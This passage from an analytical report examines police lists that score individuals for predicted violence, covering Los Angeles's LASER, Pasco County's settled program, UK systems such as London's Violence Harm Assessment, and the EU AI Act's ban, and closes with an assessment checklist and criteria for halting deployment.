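The evidence on harm is more mixed. About a fifth of the database updates described attempts to check on or contact people, and officers could not find the person in 70% of those attempts. The inspector general linked only one complaint and one use of force to the program, although the records often did not show why officers had made a stop or an arrest. The active list was 53% Latino and 31% Black, close to the 49% and 34% among people arrested for serious violent crimes. That similarity is evidence against a large racial bias in how the program selected people from among arrestees, but it does not show whether the arrests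 themselves were biased.

Homicides in the Newton area fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, after LASER began. The program also added patrols in dangerous places, and these figures are not enough to separate the effect of the patrols from that of the list. They also cover only one area over a short period, and the company that reported this success had helped to design LASER.

The police chief, Michel Moore, suspended the list in August 2018 and canceled it in 2019. According to MyNewsLA, he said the bulletins about listed people had not produced enough results to justify continuing despite criticism and doubts about the formula's fairness.

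### Pasco County's list and its settlement

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored people on their arrests and on crimes police suspected them of committing. Hollywood writes in *Person-Based Predictive Policing* that the scores fell with age and with time since the last arrest. Deputies then visited the homes of people labeled "prolific offenders." Tampa Bay Times reporters counted more than 12,500 of these checks, according to Brewminate.

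Parents could be arrested or fined without having a high score themselves. One father, Robert Jones, said deputies had come to his home hundreds of times in a year. They arrested his teenage son 16 times and Jones himself six times, including once for overgrown grass, according to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reported that another parent, Darlene Deegan, was fined $3,000 for minor code violations during repeated visits about her son.

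A separate program flagged schoolchildren as at risk. One D grade in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, or being the victim of a personal crime could count toward the flag, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students*. These facts might identify a child who needs help from a teacher, but they are very weak evidence that the child will commit a crime.

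Jones, Deegan and two other residents sued in March 2021. The sheriff's office denied that it was punishing people for future crimes. According to Insurance Journal (2021), it said the program served the community and relied on people's criminal histories or on a student's classification as at risk. A criminal history is a better starting point than rumor. However, *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained an email in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison".

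A judge dismissed the plaintiffs' equal-protection claim in March 2022 because people on the list were not a specially protected group and the law recognized no fundamental right to be free from arrest, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. The other claims were heading for trial when the sheriff settled in December 2024.

In the settlement, the sheriff's office accepted that its checks at the plaintiffs' homes had violated their rights by going beyond what any visitor may do at a front door, interfering with family relationships and infringing their liberty without due process. The office agreed to end the program permanently, and the court kept the power to enforce the agreement. *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*, from 101.5 The Vibe, reported that the settlement cost $105,000.

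The admissions in the settlement concern what deputies did with the scores, and the settlement is not a ruling that scoring people is unconstitutional. Even a perfectly accurate score would not have given deputies the right to knock on a bedroom window at night to write a citation, so an assessor has to examine the response to a score as well as the score.

### What automation improves and what it worsens

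A computer applies the same formula to everyone, so two men with identical records get the same score, whereas two officers might disagree about them. This consistency disappears if staff can add names by referral, as they did in Los Angeles, or adjust the results without giving reasons.

Software can also log every score with its date, its inputs and the version of the formula, so a reviewer can reconstruct why someone was listed on a particular day. The reviewer can use the log to find which arrest report to check, but can't tell from the log whether that report was true.

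A formula is also easier to test than an officer's judgment. A reviewer can remove gang labels from the inputs, run the formula again and count how many people drop off the list. The reviewer could also give two invented people identical records except for their addresses and see whether the scores differ. Nobody can reliably repeat these tests on an officer, because the officer will remember the first case.

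Software makes it easy to score people whom no officer would have thought to list. Chicago's first list held 426 names, and within about five years the police had scored almost 400,000 people. An error in one shared record can also affect every system that uses that record. If a clerk links an arrest to the wrong man, the next calculation repeats the mistake even after an officer has removed him from the list by hand.

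People may trust a risk score more than they would trust the records behind it. Few officers would accept a colleague's remark that a man was "probably violent" without asking why, but they may not question a score of 487 because it looks like a measurement. It would help to show the inputs alongside the score and to state what share of people with that score had the predicted outcome, so that an officer at someone's door knows if it is one in ten.

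### Systems in use and under development

Lists that use software to predict who will offend seem to be rare in American policing. Hollywood, who worked on the RAND study, found few examples when he reviewed the field in 2024. He suggested that the forecasts had been too weak and general to guide officers, and that police feared appearing to punish people for things they had not done. The Chicago models also ran only every few months or years, but the danger after a shooting can change within hours.

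British authorities have remained more interested. Besides its list of violent offenders, London's Metropolitan Police runs V100, a project that aims to identify each month the men and women who do the most harm through violence against women and girls. According to the force's *Equality Impact Assessment*, V100 takes crimes from the past 365 days in which police named the person as a suspect and scores each by its seriousness. Hampshire and Thames Valley police developed a tool to predict further harm within a year in domestic-abuse cases, according to their public transparency record.

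In prisons and probation, the Offender Assessment System scores more than 1,300 people a day for the risk of reoffending. Prisoners have complained that they could not correct false information in it, and the government planned to replace it in 2026, according to Statewatch's *UK over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*. An earlier government study found that its predictions were less accurate for Black offenders than for white ones. The system scores people the authorities already hold or supervise, so it is less like a police list of the general public, but the same tests of evidence and accuracy apply.

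The most controversial British project is research into predicting homicide, which the Ministry of Justice began in January 2023 with the Home Office and the police in London and Greater Manchester. The Manchester force shared data on 100,000 to 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects, according to Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*. Statewatch, which campaigns against such systems, obtained the documents through freedom-of-information requests.

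The ministry expected information about mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability to have "significant predictive power". Even if it does, using it can do harm that an accuracy test won't detect. Someone who tells an officer about a suicide attempt may be less willing to ask for help again if the admission could raise a murder-risk score. The ministry called the project a study of which characteristics increase the risk of homicide, according to Euronews' *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* (2025). However, its documents mention "future operationalisation", meaning use in practice, though they do not show that police have used the model to choose anyone for attention.

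The government is also considering predictive analysis for children. The Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026) summarizes the advice of a panel that first met in June 2026. Members warned that children change quickly, especially between 11 and 15, so trends from earlier data may not continue. They wanted children and families to be able to understand the results, and suggested starting with simple methods. They pointed out that identifying a child's problems achieves little if no service has the capacity to help.

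### The European Union's ban

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data. The ban would clearly cover a system that flagged a man as a likely burglar from his age, nationality and address.

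The word "solely" leaves considerable room for interpretation. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, if witnesses and camera footage connect a man to a robbery, detectives may use software to help assess his role. It is less clear how much an officer must contribute when a computer ranks thousands of people by past arrests, but an officer who merely approves each name adds almost nothing to the computer's ranking.

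The ban covers predictions of a person's risk of committing a crime, so it does not cover a model that predicts only who will be shot, even though police in Chicago used such a list to find suspects. It also does not generally apply to forecasts of where crime will happen. A points formula such as LASER's may fall outside the Act because the Act does not treat software that only follows rules written by people as an AI system. A trained model with the same inputs could fall within it.

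The EU's AI Act classes police systems as "high-risk" if they assess a person's risk of becoming a victim, or assess the risk of offending without relying solely on profiling. Their makers and users will have to meet standards for data quality, logging, accuracy and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for this group until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so an agency should check which date applies. The original timetable also gave public authorities until August 2, 2030 to bring certain older systems into line. These duties don't bind police in London because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

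### London's Violence Harm Assessment

The Violence Harm Assessment, which replaced the Gangs Violence Matrix in February 2024, scores people using the crime reports and intelligence in which they appear. To qualify, a person must appear in at least four reports, including two crime reports, or in three crime reports with a harm score of at least 2,500, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to scrap and replace ‘racist’ Gangs Violence Matrix*. The reports must come from the past 12 months, and officers cannot change a score by hand.

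The scoring draws on the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which weights an offense by the days in prison that sentencing guidelines suggest for a first offender. The force also uses a severity scale from the Office for National Statistics, so outsiders cannot safely convert its scores into prison time. On the Cambridge index alone, 2,500 points would represent almost seven years. The published wording is unclear about whether the 2,500-point threshold applies to people who qualify with four reports.

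These rules are tighter than those of many gang lists. Living in a certain area or having a cousin in a gang does not qualify a person, and the Metropolitan Police states on its public page that relatives and friends must meet the criteria themselves. The score for a crime report falls by a third after every 12 months, so a report worth 3,000 points would count for 2,000 after one year and 1,333 after two.

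However, a crime report is not a conviction. The score measures the seriousness of what police have recorded about a person, but the force uses it to find people who are "involved, or likely to be involved" in violence. The force should test separately whether the score identifies such people. It could take its list from a past date and check whether people just above the cut-off were later involved in more violence than people just below it.

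On July 3, 2026, the list held 1,632 people, of whom 452 (28%) were under 18 and 371 were in prison, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026). Since March 3, 770 people had joined and 710 had left, so the list must have held 1,572 people in March and lost 45% of that number in four months. At that rate, the average stay is about nine months, much shorter than on lists that renew people's entries for years.

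The fast turnover makes delays in answering requests more serious. Awate Suleiman, who sued over the Gangs Violence Matrix, waited 30 months for the force to confirm that he was not on it. Someone who waited that long today would probably leave the new list well before getting an answer. The force says it cannot tell most people that they are listed, because telling them would be like warning someone of an active investigation. It considers requests case by case, and anyone it refuses can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office.

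Race remains a concern. Officers recorded 62% of the people on the July 2026 list as Black, compared with 67% in March 2024 and 78% on the matrix in Amnesty's figures. Black people make up 13% of Londoners, so they were about 11 times as likely as other Londoners to be on the 2026 list, down from 24 times for the matrix. But only 45% of those listed described themselves as Black, and another 15% gave no ethnicity, so the size of the gap depends on whose description an assessor uses. Katrina Ffrench and Louise Whitfield, who worked on the case against the matrix, accepted that the new tool was more systematic but called it discriminatory and said the force could not explain the disparity. Population ratios cannot settle that dispute, and the force would have to publish comparisons with violence and test whether its scores are equally accurate for each group.

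### A checklist for automated lists

The checklist below uses the force's public page, its July 2026 figures, a Metropolitan Police freedom-of-information reply from 2024 and the rules Computer Weekly reported. "Not disclosed" means these sources do not give the answer, though the force may hold the evidence internally.

| Test | Pass condition | Violence Harm Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The force names the outcome it predicts and limits use to that purpose | **Partly met.** The purpose is to find the most harmful violent offenders, but the predicted outcome and period are not disclosed |
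| Entry rule | An outsider can apply the inputs, weights and cut-off and get the same result | **Partly met.** Report counts and one cut-off are public, but the full weights are not disclosed |
| Evidence | Independent auditors find sound sources for at least 95% of sampled inputs | **Not disclosed** |
| Accuracy | On later data, people above the cut-off have the predicted outcome clearly more often than those just below it | **Not disclosed** |
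| Racial disparity | The force compares the list with violence benchmarks and publishes error rates by group | **Partly met.** The racial make-up is public, but error rates are not disclosed |
| Access | Only staff who need a score can see it, and software logs each search | **Partly met.** The force keeps the list internal, but who can search it is not disclosed |
| Action | Officers need separate legal grounds for any stop, search or home visit | **Not disclosed** |
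| Notice | The force tells people, or an outside reviewer approves each decision not to | **Not met.** The force does not tell most people |
| Objection | A person can contest the inputs before someone outside the unit | **Partly met.** People can request their data and complain to a regulator, but the force may withhold the grounds |
| Age of inputs | Old reports lose weight and people drop off without a request | **Met.** Recent reports are required, and turnover is high |
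| Retesting | An outside body checks the formula every year and publishes the result | **Partly met.** The mayor's policing office is due to review it annually, but no results appear in these sources |
| Deletion | The force erases old scores or archives them out of officers' reach | **Not disclosed** |
| Benefit | A fair comparison shows less violence with the list than without it | **Not disclosed** |

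The 95% condition is a judgment, and a force could reasonably require a higher figure where a score may lead to an arrest. The force should set the figure before the audit so that it cannot lower the standard to fit the result.

The 2024 reply offers some evidence that the force corrects the list. Local police units had asked to remove five people, and the force removed all five. But the reply does not show how many listed people asked to be removed, or whether any of them succeeded.

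### Which failures should stop deployment

A force should not use a score against individuals if it cannot trace the inputs to their sources, because neither the police nor the listed person could then correct a mistake. It should also stop using the score if it has never tested the predictions against later events, or if people above the cut-off turn out to be no more dangerous than those just below it. An untested model can run in the background while researchers compare its predictions with what happens, but officers should not see the names it flags.

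Improving the formula cannot fix every failure. If deputies treat a score as permission to search people or harass their families, a more accurate model will only change whom they target. The force must end those practices before it uses any list. It should also suspend a system if the supplier will not let independent reviewers inspect it, or if a score can lead to serious consequences that nobody outside the police can review.

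A force can repair other faults while the system runs. It can correct isolated records, update its training, limit access and publish missing figures. If recalculation is overdue, it can hide the scores until they are updated. Each repair needs a deadline, with the affected scores suspended if the force misses it, because a temporary delay in Chicago lasted more than two years.

The first step for the Violence Harm Assessment is to obtain the missing evidence on sources and accuracy. If the Metropolitan Police has never collected it, the force should stop using the scores to choose people for attention until it has. If the evidence is sound, the force could fix the lack of notice by having an outside reviewer examine the secret entries, starting with the 452 children, and decide whom it can safely tell.

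Stopping a system also means removing its results from everywhere they have gone. When Chicago ended its program, the inspector general told the police to delete scores from their databases, remove references to them from official orders, inform commanders, and cut off outside agencies, including any that received scores indirectly by email. Arrest reports that quoted a score would still exist, so a department that shuts down a model should attach a correction to them. Otherwise, a prosecutor who opens one years later could mistake an abandoned prediction for evidence.
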